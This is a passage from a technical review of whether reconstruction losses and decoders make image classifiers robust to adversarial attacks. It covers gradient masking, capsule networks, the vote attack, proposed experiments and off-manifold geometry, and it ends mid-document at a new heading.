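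The same paper examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven worked in a way that made their gradients unusable, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Some used steps that have no derivative, some added randomness, and some repeated a computation so often that the gradient vanished or exploded. An ordinary convolutional classifier has none of these features once its decoder is removed, so any gradient masking would have to be a by-product of training. Capsule networks differ because their routing repeats a computation several times.

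The paper lists five warning signs.

| Warning sign | Why it suggests masking |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack is stronger in principle, so it is probably stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| An attack with no limit on its budget fails on some images | With no limit, the attacker could replace the image entirely |
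| Random sampling finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack misses | Following a useful gradient should work better than guessing, even with 100,000 guesses |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | Every smaller perturbation is still allowed |

A network can have masked gradients and show none of these signs, a warning given in the paper itself. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic et al., 2022) makes this its main point about defences that inject random noise.

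### Looking for the signs in the reconstruction experiments

Killian and colleagues claim that reconstruction helps particularly against black-box attacks, which is not a sign of gradient masking. A white-box attack should be stronger than a transferred one, and it is if the network is harder to fool with transferred perturbations than with perturbations computed on its own gradients. Masking would tend to produce a large gain against white-box attacks and little or none against transferred ones.

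However, the expected order does not prove that a network is robust, because a poor surrogate produces it for any target. Kim and colleagues' autoencoder-classifier chain also had the expected order on MNIST, yet white-box PGD fooled it on nearly every image. FGSM results alone cannot prove robustness either, because checking two of the five signs requires comparing them with an iterative attack or random sampling, and Killian and colleagues used neither.

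One of the signs seems to appear in Duan and colleagues' MNIST results. White-box FGSM at ε = 0.3 fooled their plain network more often than the 150-round query attack did (96.7% against 62.5%), but it fooled the network with the decoder less often (16.2% against 57.8%). The query attack changes small groups of pixels, so the two attacks may not have had comparable budgets. Even so, the BIM results described earlier show that FGSM missed some adversarial inputs on the regularised network.

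### Three networks with decoders under PGD

Qin and colleagues ran single-step and iterative attacks on networks trained to reconstruct their inputs. The table shows how often each attack made a network assign any wrong label. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets.

| Dataset and attack | Capsule network | Convolutional, class-conditional decoder | Convolutional, plain decoder |
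|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 11% | 85% | 64% |
| MNIST, PGD | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 35% | 74% | 62% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN, FGSM | 74% | 87% | 88% |
| SVHN, PGD | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The capsule network's robustness lead over the convolutional networks on MNIST is 53 to 74 points under FGSM but one point under PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would greatly overstate its advantage.

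Part of the difference between FGSM and PGD may come from perturbation size. Qin and colleagues list a step size of 0.05 for their FGSM-based attacks. If FGSM took a single step of that size, it used only a sixth of the perturbation budget on MNIST and half on the other datasets.

All three networks have decoders, so the table gives only an upper limit on how much the reconstruction loss contributed. Accuracy without the loss cannot be below zero, so the loss cannot have added more than the accuracy each network keeps under attack. Under PGD at these budgets, that is about 1 point for the capsule network on MNIST and SVHN, 13 points on Fashion-MNIST, and almost nothing for the convolutional networks on any dataset. The loss could still help more at smaller budgets, as it did in Kim and colleagues' comparison of reconstruction weights.

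The two convolutional networks differ only in their decoders. Under FGSM, the network with the plain decoder does better on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but the difference disappears under PGD. When the attack must produce a particular wrong label, PGD succeeds less often against the class-conditional network: 95% against 100% on MNIST, 89% against 98% on Fashion-MNIST and 99% against 100% on SVHN. Class-conditional reconstruction may make it a little harder to force a chosen label, but it does not stop PGD from causing an error.

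### The dispute over capsule networks

The idea that capsule networks resist white-box attacks goes back to *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018). Its capsules represent an object's position and orientation with a 4 × 4 matrix, and its routing procedure finds clusters of matching predictions. The paper describes no decoder or reconstruction loss, so reconstruction does not explain its results.

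On photographs of five kinds of toy, FGSM and BIM both did much less damage to the capsule network than to a convolutional one. At a budget of only 0.2, FGSM pushed the convolutional network's accuracy well below the 20% expected from guessing, while the capsule network's accuracy did not fall below 20% at any budget tested.

Hinton and colleagues checked for one form of gradient masking, in which a network can look robust because its gradients are too small for the computer to represent. The capsule network had fewer gradient values of exactly zero than the convolutional network, though its gradients were about 100 times smaller. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient value, so this difference in size should not matter. The check does not rule out gradients that are large enough but point in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

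Hinton and colleagues' other results leave that possibility open. An effective untargeted attack at a large budget should drive accuracy close to zero, as FGSM nearly did with the convolutional network. The capsule network's accuracy instead levelled off at the rate of guessing, which suggests that FGSM was disturbing the image without steering the network towards an error. They also computed perturbations on one convolutional network and tried them on the capsule network and a second convolutional network. The capsule network did not do noticeably better than the second convolutional network, so its advantage appeared only when the attack used the capsule network's own gradients.

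Michels and colleagues disputed the general claim a year later. They used attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the network. The Carlini–Wagner attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, while DeepFool and the query-based Boundary Attack succeeded with any wrong label. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves towards the nearest decision boundary. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the changes, first for the convolutional network and then for the capsule network. Larger numbers mean the network is harder to fool.

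| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 |

With all three attacks, the capsule network was harder to fool on MNIST and easier to fool on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, it was harder to fool only with DeepFool. Michels and colleagues concluded that capsule networks are not more robust in general and that it is hard to say which type of network is more vulnerable.

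The perturbation sizes DeepFool reports for the capsule networks are probably too high. DeepFool accepts any wrong label, so it should need no larger a change than Carlini–Wagner, which must reach a particular label. It found smaller changes than Carlini–Wagner for the convolutional networks on every dataset, but larger ones for the capsule networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. The two attacks were run on different random samples of images, but the pattern suggests that DeepFool missed smaller perturbations because linear approximations work poorly on capsule networks.

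Michels and colleagues trained the capsule networks with a reconstruction loss but do not mention using one for the convolutional networks. If the loss gave strong protection on CIFAR-10, something else about the capsule networks must have cancelled that protection.

Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, then looked for the reason that ordinary attacks do poorly. They suspected the routing, and designed an attack that bypasses it. The normal network weights the lower capsules' predictions, or votes, ûⱼ|ᵢ by the routing coefficients. The vote attack takes their plain average over the N lower capsules and squashes it:

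v̄ⱼ = squash((1/N) · Σᵢ ûⱼ|ᵢ)

The attack then uses the lengths of these averaged vectors as class scores and adjusts the image to raise the classification loss. Its gradients don't pass through the routing, but the complete network, including the routing, classifies the altered image.

The experiments compared a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, with a capsule network that uses the same convolutional layers to produce its lower capsules. The perturbation budget was 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.047 on SVHN. The figures are robust accuracies averaged over five runs.

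| Dataset and method | ResNet18 | Capsule network, ordinary attack | Capsule network, vote attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 16.6% | 44.55% | 26.21% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0% | 17.3% | 4.83% |
| SVHN, FGSM | 14.57% | 58.32% | 49.16% |
| SVHN, PGD | 0.06% | 34.82% | 8.11% |

The vote attack, which bypasses the routing, removes most of the capsule network's lead under PGD. Gu and colleagues do not take the remaining lead as proof of robustness, because the capsule network has more parameters and a better attack might lower its accuracy further. With adversarial training, the lead disappears. The capsule network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 43.65% under the vote attack, compared with 43.91% for the ResNet18 under PGD.

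In Gu and colleagues' transfer tests, PGD images computed on a ResNet18 fooled the capsule network 97.5% of the time, while white-box PGD through the routing fooled it about 83% of the time. They attribute the high transfer rate to the shared convolutional design, which is plausible, but a white-box attack should still have done at least as well. Their white-box attack may therefore have been too weak, though the comparison is approximate because they do not define the transfer rate precisely.

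The vote attack also works on smaller capsule networks with decoders, similar to those of Qin and colleagues. Attacking the votes instead of the output capsules raised FGSM's success rate from 13.3% to 38.8% on MNIST and from 40.2% to 74.8% on Fashion-MNIST. FGSM through the routing, the kind of white-box attack Killian and colleagues appear to have used, therefore misses many perturbations that a single step can find.

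More recent results are mixed. Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023), in *RobCaps*, compared DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network trained with a reconstruction loss, with ResNet20. On CIFAR-10, PGD at ε = 0.005 left DeepCaps with 37.49% accuracy and ResNet20 with 1.41%. ResNet20 did better on MNIST at ε = 0.05, with 86.78% accuracy compared with 1.20% for DeepCaps.

Marchisio and colleagues also tried different versions of the routing and concluded that it contributes little to robustness. This is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' explanation, because if the routing masks gradients, changing it should change accuracy under PGD. But the architectures differ, and Marchisio and colleagues changed the routing only in the last capsule layer. Their white-box attacks were PGD and Carlini–Wagner, so it is unknown how DeepCaps would perform under a vote attack.

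### A test that could settle the question

None of these comparisons isolates the reconstruction loss under strong attacks. A decisive experiment would train one network with and without the loss and apply the same attacks to both.

The tester first trains the network at λ = 0 and at several positive values, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. All versions should use the same encoder, classification head, classification loss, data and training schedule. The tester also states whether the reconstruction error is summed or averaged over pixels. The tester should choose the best λ on a separate validation set, because choosing it on the test images would exaggerate the gain.

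Each setting needs several training runs from different random seeds. Suppose accuracy under attack has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. With five runs per setting, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.95 points, so a gain of 1 point could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take 18 runs per setting. Using the same seeds with and without the decoder may reduce this number, because each regularised network can then be compared with a plain one trained from the same seed.

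An evaluation should test perturbation budgets from zero up to a size that fools nearly every network, and state the pixel scale. At ε = 0.5 on raw pixels in [0, 1], an attack can turn every image into the same grey square, so accuracy well above 10% on a balanced ten-class test set means the attack isn't working properly.

The tester then runs PGD from many random starting points and counts an image as robust only if every run fails. If doubling the number of steps noticeably lowers accuracy, the attack had not converged.

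AutoAttack comes next, because PGD can fail even with many steps. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) ran several configurations of PGD with thousands of steps on MNIST networks and found that AutoAttack reliably did better. AutoAttack already includes one query attack, Square, which needs no gradients. A label-only attack such as the Boundary Attack would also cover networks whose gradients and confidence scores both mislead the attacker.

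Anyone testing a capsule network should also include the vote attack and avoid attacking the margin loss directly. If the true class has a vector of length 0.95 and the other nine have length 0.05, the margin loss is exactly zero. Its gradient is also zero, so FGSM has no direction in which to change the input. In their ordinary attack, Gu and colleagues instead divide each length by the sum of all ten, which gives the true class a probability of 0.95/1.40 = 0.68. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.39, and its gradient is usable.

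Testing with transferred attacks requires a two-by-two design. The tester trains surrogates with and without the decoder, using different seeds from the targets, and attacks both kinds of target with both kinds of surrogate. The made-up accuracies below show why a single surrogate is not enough.

| Surrogate | Target without decoder | Target with decoder | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: without decoder | 40% | 60% | +20 |
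| Case A: with decoder | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| Case B: without decoder | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| Case B: with decoder | 45% | 65% | +20 |

In case A, the decoder only makes the target different from a plain surrogate. An attacker who guesses that the target had a decoder can train a matching surrogate with no loss of attack success. In case B, the regularised target is harder to fool whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Killian and colleagues used a single surrogate, which had no decoder. This corresponds to the top row of either case, so their experiment could not distinguish the two cases.

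If the regularised network is more accurate than the baseline under PGD, AutoAttack and the query attacks, and the gap is larger than any difference in clean accuracy, the reconstruction loss makes the network more robust at the attack budgets tested. If the gap disappears when AutoAttack or a query attack replaces PGD, that would suggest gradient masking, especially if the query attack succeeds on images where PGD failed.

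If the reconstruction loss improved robustness to attacks transferred from both surrogates but not to white-box attacks, that would support a limited form of the claim about black-box attacks. The loss would protect a network from attackers who rely on transfer, as long as the network's weights stay secret. If query attacks also removed the gain, the loss would not protect a network that answers unlimited queries.

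If no value of λ gave a gain larger than the variation between seeds, the earlier results would most likely be due to weak attacks, lucky training runs or poorly trained baselines. If a capsule network showed a gain but a convolutional one did not, the effect would depend on the architecture, and the vote attack would then show whether routing was hiding the adversarial inputs.

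## Does reconstruction make a network ignore directions off the data manifold?

A reconstruction loss would be likely to help against strong attacks if it removed the sensitivity that those attacks exploit. According to the usual explanation of the gains, it does so in four steps:

1. Adversarial perturbations point mostly off the data manifold.
2. A decoder can rebuild an image only if the features record where the image lies along the manifold.
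3. Features with limited room have no capacity left for other directions, so they stop responding to them.
4. The classifier reads its label from these features, so it ignores off-manifold changes as well.

An ordinary reconstruction loss does nothing to reduce an encoder's response to a direction in which the training images never vary, so features that record some directions don't necessarily ignore the rest.

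### Where adversarial perturbations point

The cleanest measurement uses images whose manifold is known exactly. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them by known amounts. They attacked a classifier with PGD and, for each adversarial image, searched for the nearest image that the same letter and font could produce. The nearest image was almost always the original test image, so the perturbation had moved it almost straight off the manifold. They found the same with handwritten characters, approximating the manifold around each image by the span of its 50 nearest neighbours.

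Such a result is less striking than it sounds, because nearly every direction leads off a low-dimensional manifold. With 784 pixels and a 50-dimensional span, a random change would have about 97% of its length outside the span.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain why a network might be especially sensitive to directions off the data manifold. A classifier is trained only on images near the manifold, so the decision boundary can take any shape elsewhere. In their model, the boundary first moves close to the whole manifold and then forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold keep the dimples shallow but also let an attacker cross the boundary with a tiny step.

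To test this, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder and split ℓ2 PGD perturbations into a part along it and a part perpendicular to it. They also reran the attack with each step restricted to one part or the other. The table also lists the values a random direction would give.

| Measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold dimensions, out of all input dimensions | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
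| Length of the perturbation ÷ length of its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Share of the attack's effect due to the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| The same share if the network's gradient were random | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Length of on-manifold attacks, relative to unrestricted ones | 364% | 623% | 570% |
| Length of off-manifold attacks, relative to unrestricted ones | 103% | 101% | 102% |

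The on-manifold part of the perturbations has little effect. Its share is close to the chance value on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and four times the chance value on MNIST, and it falls below chance only on CIFAR-10. These figures therefore give little evidence that the networks are especially sensitive to off-manifold directions. Attacks may use these directions simply because they make up 96% to 98% of all directions. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a classifier's gradients frequently point away from the manifold of an image generator, but this finding also needs to be compared with chance.

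The large number of off-manifold directions is enough for the argument about reconstruction. If a network ignored all of them and otherwise stayed the same, an attacker would need perturbations about 3.6 to 6.2 times as long, which is a rough upper limit on how much this mechanism could improve robustness.

The estimate depends on the quality of the autoencoder, which was poor at the scale of adversarial perturbations. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, or roughly 2, 26 and 260 times the length of a typical unrestricted perturbation. Shamir and colleagues may therefore have counted much of the fine detail of natural images as off-manifold.

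A defence would also have to suppress many directions at once. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary point around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and flattened it.

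In an MNIST experiment, Johnson and Rim used a network's weights to compute a small subspace of sensitive directions, then removed the part of each adversarial perturbation that lay in it. The attack's success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it only to 25.42%. This doesn't show that only a few directions matter, because they altered perturbations that the attack had already found. An attacker who searched again in the remaining directions could do better, and the slow growth that Paiton and colleagues measured suggests that the next-best directions are often nearly as good.

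Suppressing off-manifold responses would not remove the adversarial images that lie on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found such images by changing the internal code of an image generator instead of the pixels. The results included an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. These images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial ones, and Stutz and colleagues regard them as generalisation errors, which more training data would reduce.

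### What the features have to record

If two images x₁ and x₂ have the same features, the decoder produces the same picture x̂ for both. The best compromise is their average, so

‖x₁ − x̂‖² + ‖x₂ − x̂‖² ≥ ½‖x₁ − x₂‖²

If two 7s a distance of 4 apart had the same features, they would also have the same reconstruction, and their squared errors would sum to at least 8. A low reconstruction loss is therefore possible only if the features distinguish images along the manifold, as the argument requires.

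But ordinary classifiers already retain much of this information. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator to reconstruct photographs from the final class scores of ImageNet classifiers. Even when the classifiers had no adversarial training, the reconstructions preserved colours, textures and backgrounds, though not the scene's left-right orientation or the exact positions of objects.

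The inequality applies only to pairs of training images. It doesn't limit how much the features can change when an image moves off the manifold, so features can satisfy it while responding strongly to every direction.

### Why the loss leaves unused directions alone

The linear autoencoder described earlier shows this exactly. With encoder matrix W, decoder matrix D and error e = x − DWx, a small change dW in the encoder changes ‖e‖² by −2eᵀD·dW·x, which gives the gradient

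∇_W ‖x − DWx‖² = −2Dᵀ(x − DWx)xᵀ

Suppose that all training images lie in a subspace and that u is a direction perpendicular to it, so that xᵀu = 0 for every training image. After one step with learning rate η, the encoder's response to u is

Wu + 2ηDᵀ(x − DWx)(xᵀu) = Wu

The response never changes from its random starting value. Adding the classification loss makes no difference, because that loss also depends on the encoder only through Wx. Its gradient is some vector times xᵀ, so the product with u is again zero. This holds for every value of the reconstruction weight λ.

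A two-pixel example shows how a network can stay sensitive to a direction off the data manifold. All the training images lie on the horizontal axis, so their second pixel is always 0. The encoder computes one feature with weights (0.5, 0.8), and the decoder copies the feature into the first pixel. For the image (1, 0), the reconstruction is (0.5, 0) and the gradient of the squared error with respect to the weights is (−1, 0). A step with η = 0.1 changes the weights to (0.6, 0.8), and further training takes them to (1, 0.8), where reconstruction is perfect. If the classifier labels images by the sign of the feature, the image (0.3, 0) is positive. Lowering its second pixel by 0.4 changes the feature from 0.3 to −0.02 and flips the label.

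Reconstruction could still help here without suppressing anything. The response to the first pixel doubled while the response to the second stayed the same. The head could then halve its weight on the feature and keep its output on the same scale, which would halve the effect of the off-manifold change. But the classification loss can raise the useful response without reconstruction, so it is unclear how much, if anything, reconstruction adds.

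Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove what the leftover weights do in a nonlinear classifier. Their network has one hidden layer of m units, trains only that layer's weights, and receives d-dimensional inputs from a subspace that leaves out ℓ dimensions. If k units are active for an input, then with high probability the part of the output's gradient that points off the subspace has length at least

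√(kℓ / 2md)

With 784 pixels, data confined to 153 dimensions and half the units active, the bound is 0.45. It increases with the number of unused directions.

They also prove that moving along a single off-subspace direction can flip the label of any input in the subspace. Unlike the gradient bound, this theorem requires ℓ to be much larger than the number of hidden units, and for 784-pixel inputs it covers networks with at most three hidden units.

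Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, does remove these responses. Melamed and colleagues show that weight decay of strength ρ multiplies the off-subspace weights by (1 − ηρ)ᵀ over T steps. With common settings, removal can take very long. Shamir and colleagues trained their MNIST classifier with η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.0001 for 40 passes in batches of 200, which is 12,000 steps. The factor is then 0.988, a reduction of 1.2%. To guarantee a small off-subspace gradient, Melamed and colleagues use a factor of 1/√(2d), which is 0.025 for MNIST. Reaching that factor with these settings would take about 3.7 million steps.

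Starting with smaller weights is a quicker remedy. Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST onto a 32-dimensional subspace and trained three-layer networks, dividing the first layer's initial weights by various factors. With smaller initial weights, attacks off the subspace needed larger perturbations, while attacks within it were almost unaffected. A test of reconstruction should therefore give both networks the same initial weights and weight decay, since either can change off-manifold robustness without a decoder.

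Real images fit the assumption only approximately. In MNIST, 86 of the 784 principal directions hold 90% of the variance and 153 hold 95%. In CIFAR-10, the figures are 98 and 216 of 3,072. The remaining directions have small but often nonzero variance. The manifold also curves, so a direction that leads off it at one image may run along it at another. Melamed and colleagues leave this case as an open problem. In a convolutional network, the filters train on small patches, which can vary in every direction even if whole images do not. The exact result therefore no longer holds, but this gives no reason to expect the network to suppress off-manifold directions.

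### When limited room suppresses a direction

If the images vary a little along u, the loss affects how the encoder responds to u. For centred images with variance v along a principal direction u, the average gradient applied to u is −2vDᵀ(u − DWu). If the encoder has room for every direction, training moves the reconstruction of u towards u. The encoder therefore learns to respond to rare, faint variations rather than ignore them, although it learns slowly when v is small.

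A tight bottleneck reverses this. Baldi and Hornik proved in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989) that the best linear autoencoder with k features keeps the k directions of highest variance and discards the others. Once the decoder's columns are all perpendicular to u, then Dᵀu = 0 and each step changes the encoder's response by

−2ηv · DᵀD(Wu)

which shrinks it towards zero. The shrinkage is proportional to v. If the decoder's columns have unit length and are perpendicular to one another, and η = 0.1, the response to a direction with variance 0.01 halves in about 350 steps. With variance 0.000001 it takes about 3.5 million steps, and with zero variance it never happens. A bottleneck therefore removes the response to directions in which images vary slightly, but leaves untouched the ones in which they never vary.

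Some networks in earlier experiments had tight bottlenecks, such as the 16 numbers in the digit network of Sabour and colleagues. But class-conditional reconstruction trains only the capsule for the true class. An attacker who wants a 4 labelled as a 9 can try to lengthen the capsule for 9, and the reconstruction loss does not constrain how that capsule responds to images of 4s.

A nonlinear network can also avoid the trade-off between its limited room and the number of directions it represents. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small autoencoders to pass 100 input features through 20 hidden units and a ReLU, which sets negative outputs to zero. The networks could represent only about as many features as they had units when every feature was present in every input, but they represented more when most features were absent from most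 inputs. They did this by giving features overlapping directions, which is called superposition and does little harm if few features are active at once.

However, an attacker can activate many overlapping features together. Suppose each of the other 99 features overlaps with a target feature by 0.2, which is about the smallest even overlap for 100 directions in 20 dimensions. Changing each of these 99 features by 0.05 makes a perturbation of length 0.5 and shifts the target by 0.99, twice as much as changing the target alone by 0.5. In the experiments, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and adversarial training reduced both.

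Gorton and Lewis's inputs vary along all 100 directions, so their experiment does not test off-manifold attacks. It also measures vulnerability as reconstruction error instead of wrong labels. But it undermines the claim that a layer with limited room must ignore features it cannot store separately. If most features of natural images are also absent from any one image, a narrow layer may pack them together and become easier to attack.

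### Noise and contraction

Adding noise to the input during training supplies the signal that plain reconstruction lacks. A linear denoiser receives x plus noise of variance σ² and tries to recover x. If it multiplies each direction by a factor a, its expected squared error along a direction with variance v is

(1 − a)²v + a²σ²

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error, which is lowest at a = 1, and the second is the noise that passes through, which is lowest at a = 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = v/(v + σ²). With σ² = 0.1, the factor is 0.91 for a direction with variance 1 and 0.09 for one with variance 0.01. The table gives the final factor for each kind of linear autoencoder.

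| Training | v = 1 | v = 0.01 | v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reconstruction, room for every direction | 1 | 1 | encoder's response stays at its starting value |
| Plain reconstruction, room only for directions with v = 1 | 1 | 0 | encoder's response stays at its starting value |
| Denoising with σ² = 0.1, room for every direction | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |

Only denoising removes the response to directions in which the images never vary.

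Contractive autoencoders, which Rifai, Vincent and colleagues introduced in 2011, achieve a similar effect without noise. They penalise the squared derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. For a linear encoder these derivatives are the entries of W, so the penalty is a form of weight decay. It shrinks the response to every direction, and the reconstruction loss counteracts this shrinkage only in directions along which the images vary.

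Alain and Bengio linked the two methods in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data-Generating Distribution* (2014). For small noise, denoising is approximately plain reconstruction plus σ² times the squared derivatives of the whole autoencoder, which matches the two terms in the linear formula. The paper also contains the theorem mentioned earlier, that a denoiser's correction divided by σ² approaches the gradient of the log density. In the linear case, the scaled correction is −x/(v + σ²). As the noise vanishes, this tends to −x/v, the gradient of the log density for a normal distribution with variance v. In that limit, the pull towards the centre is 100 times as strong for v = 0.01 as for v = 1.

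Generative models trained on noisy images show the same contraction on a curved manifold. A learned flow is a network that moves random noise step by step towards natural images. In an MNIST experiment, *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) displaces the starting noise by a distance of 2 in random directions and follows the flow almost to its end. The outputs are still valid digits, and 24 of 784 directions account for 95% of the variation between the displaced and original outputs. The contraction happens as the flow runs, so a defence built on it would have to run the flow at test time.

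If the classifier also trains on the noisy images, any change in robustness could come from the noise rather than from reconstruction. The inputs now vary along the unused directions, so the classification loss also has a gradient in those directions. Shamir and colleagues point out that random noise lies mostly off the manifold, so training on it should deepen the dimples in the decision boundary much as adversarial training does. An experiment that combines noise with reconstruction would therefore need a control network trained on the same noise without a decoder.

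Random noise is also an inefficient way to find a network's most sensitive directions. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, compare how strongly each kind of training penalises sensitivity. For perturbations of length ε, the penalties are approximately

adversarial: (ε²/2) · s₁  random: (ε²/2n) · (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

where n is the number of input dimensions and s₁ is the largest of the sensitivities sᵢ. If an MNIST network were sensitive in only one direction, random noise would penalise it 784 times less than an adversarial perturbation of the same length.

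### From features to labels

If the features do not change at all along a direction, the predicted label cannot change either. Partial suppression does not guarantee this, because the classification head can multiply a response of 0.09 by 11 and restore its full effect. Training on the classification loss encourages this whenever the direction helps predict labels. A wide layer can also use some units for reconstruction and others for classification, so that suppressing the direction in the reconstruction units leaves the classifier unchanged.

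Robust networks may not get their robustness from ignoring off-manifold directions. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. For a standard network with no robust accuracy, the resulting images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions. The natural images of a class spread over about ten by the same measure. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher when the images found from noise spread over fewer dimensions.

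A network that ignored every off-manifold direction would also have a region of nearly full dimension, because one could change an image freely along those directions without lowering the probability. The correlation therefore suggests that the most robust networks do something else, such as becoming less confident as an image moves off the manifold. But the 90% threshold complicates this reading because it excludes many natural images. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to test images they classify correctly.

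Researchers could test the off-manifold argument by running the restricted attacks of Shamir and colleagues on networks trained with several values of λ. If the argument is right, the perturbation needed for an off-manifold attack should grow as λ rises, while the perturbation needed for an on-manifold attack should change little. Kim and colleagues and Duan and colleagues report accuracy or attack success without separating the two kinds of attack, so their results cannot show whether the gains came from this mechanism.

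### Robust features and fine detail

Kim and colleagues' explanation, that features learned without labels react less to attacks, is an alternative to the off-manifold argument. Similarly, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes robust features, which are patterns that people can recognise, from non-robust features, which help to predict the label but which people do not notice. On this view, reconstruction would help if it made the classifier rely more on robust features.

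To support the distinction, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image so that a network misclassified it, then trained a new network on the altered images with the wrong labels. The new network classified a significant share of ordinary test images correctly, as if the perturbations contained real information about the classes. Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, in which the altered images form a shifted copy of the manifold and training on that copy produces a decision boundary close to the original one. They equate non-robust features with off-manifold directions and call the two accounts complementary.

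The equation cannot hold exactly, because a feature that predicts the labels of natural images must vary between those images. The accounts therefore differ on what the decoder would do. If attacks exploit directions in which images never vary, plain reconstruction does not affect those directions, so the network remains vulnerable. If attacks exploit faint but predictive detail, the network also remains vulnerable, because a decoder with enough room preserves that detail when reconstructing it lowers the loss.

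A tight bottleneck would favour robust features. Omitting a direction with variance v adds v to the squared error, so the autoencoder discards the directions with the least variance first, however well they predict the label. These are also the directions along which an attacker needs the smallest change to move an image by one standard deviation. The change needed is 0.1 along a direction with variance 0.01, compared with 1 along a direction with variance 1.

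In a wider layer, reconstruction could have the opposite effect, because an attacker can use any extra detail the decoder preserves if the head gives it weight. If this is right, reconstruction should help most when there are few features, and help less or even do harm as the layer widens. Kim and colleagues varied λ but not the number of features, so their results do not test this prediction.

### Robust networks are easier to invert

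Supporters of reconstruction can cite evidence that robust networks preserve more of their input. Teterwak and colleagues trained their image generator on the class scores of two versions of ResNet-152, one with adversarial training and one without. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 images and judged the robust network's reconstruction closer to the original 76.5% of the time. The robust network's reconstructions were also closer on a perceptual measure of distance, at 0.314 compared with 0.376 for the standard network.

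Engstrom and colleagues (2019) had found that robust networks are easier to invert by gradient descent on the pixels, possibly only because their gradients are better behaved. Teterwak and colleagues used a trained generator, which does not need those gradients, so their result suggests that the robust network's scores contain more recoverable detail.

Terzi and colleagues add that a network can keep a detail without using it. They estimate how much noise each weight can tolerate before classification gets worse, add that much noise, and reconstruct the image from the resulting features. The reconstruction should lose detail that isn't needed for classification. By this measure, adversarial training reduces the information that the classifier effectively uses, even though the input can still be reconstructed from the features without added noise. The robustness may therefore come from using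 less detail, while a reconstruction loss only trains the network to keep detail.

All of this evidence shows that adversarial training leads to invertibility, but invertibility does not guarantee robustness. If we add a copy of the input pixels to the features of any easily fooled classifier and give the copy zero weight in the classification head, a decoder can rebuild every image perfectly from the copy, with zero reconstruction loss. The classifier still gives every input, including every adversarial one, the same label as before.

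## Why the gain could be larger against transferred attacks

If training with a decoder makes a network less sensitive to off-manifold changes, which a plain reconstruction loss may not do, it should help against every attack that exploits this sensitivity. Reduced sensitivity therefore does not explain why Killian and colleagues saw the larger gain against transferred attacks. An explanation must also allow for the opposite result of Duan and colleagues, whose decoder helped greatly against white-box FGSM but not noticeably against a transferred attack.

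### Gradient size and gradient angle

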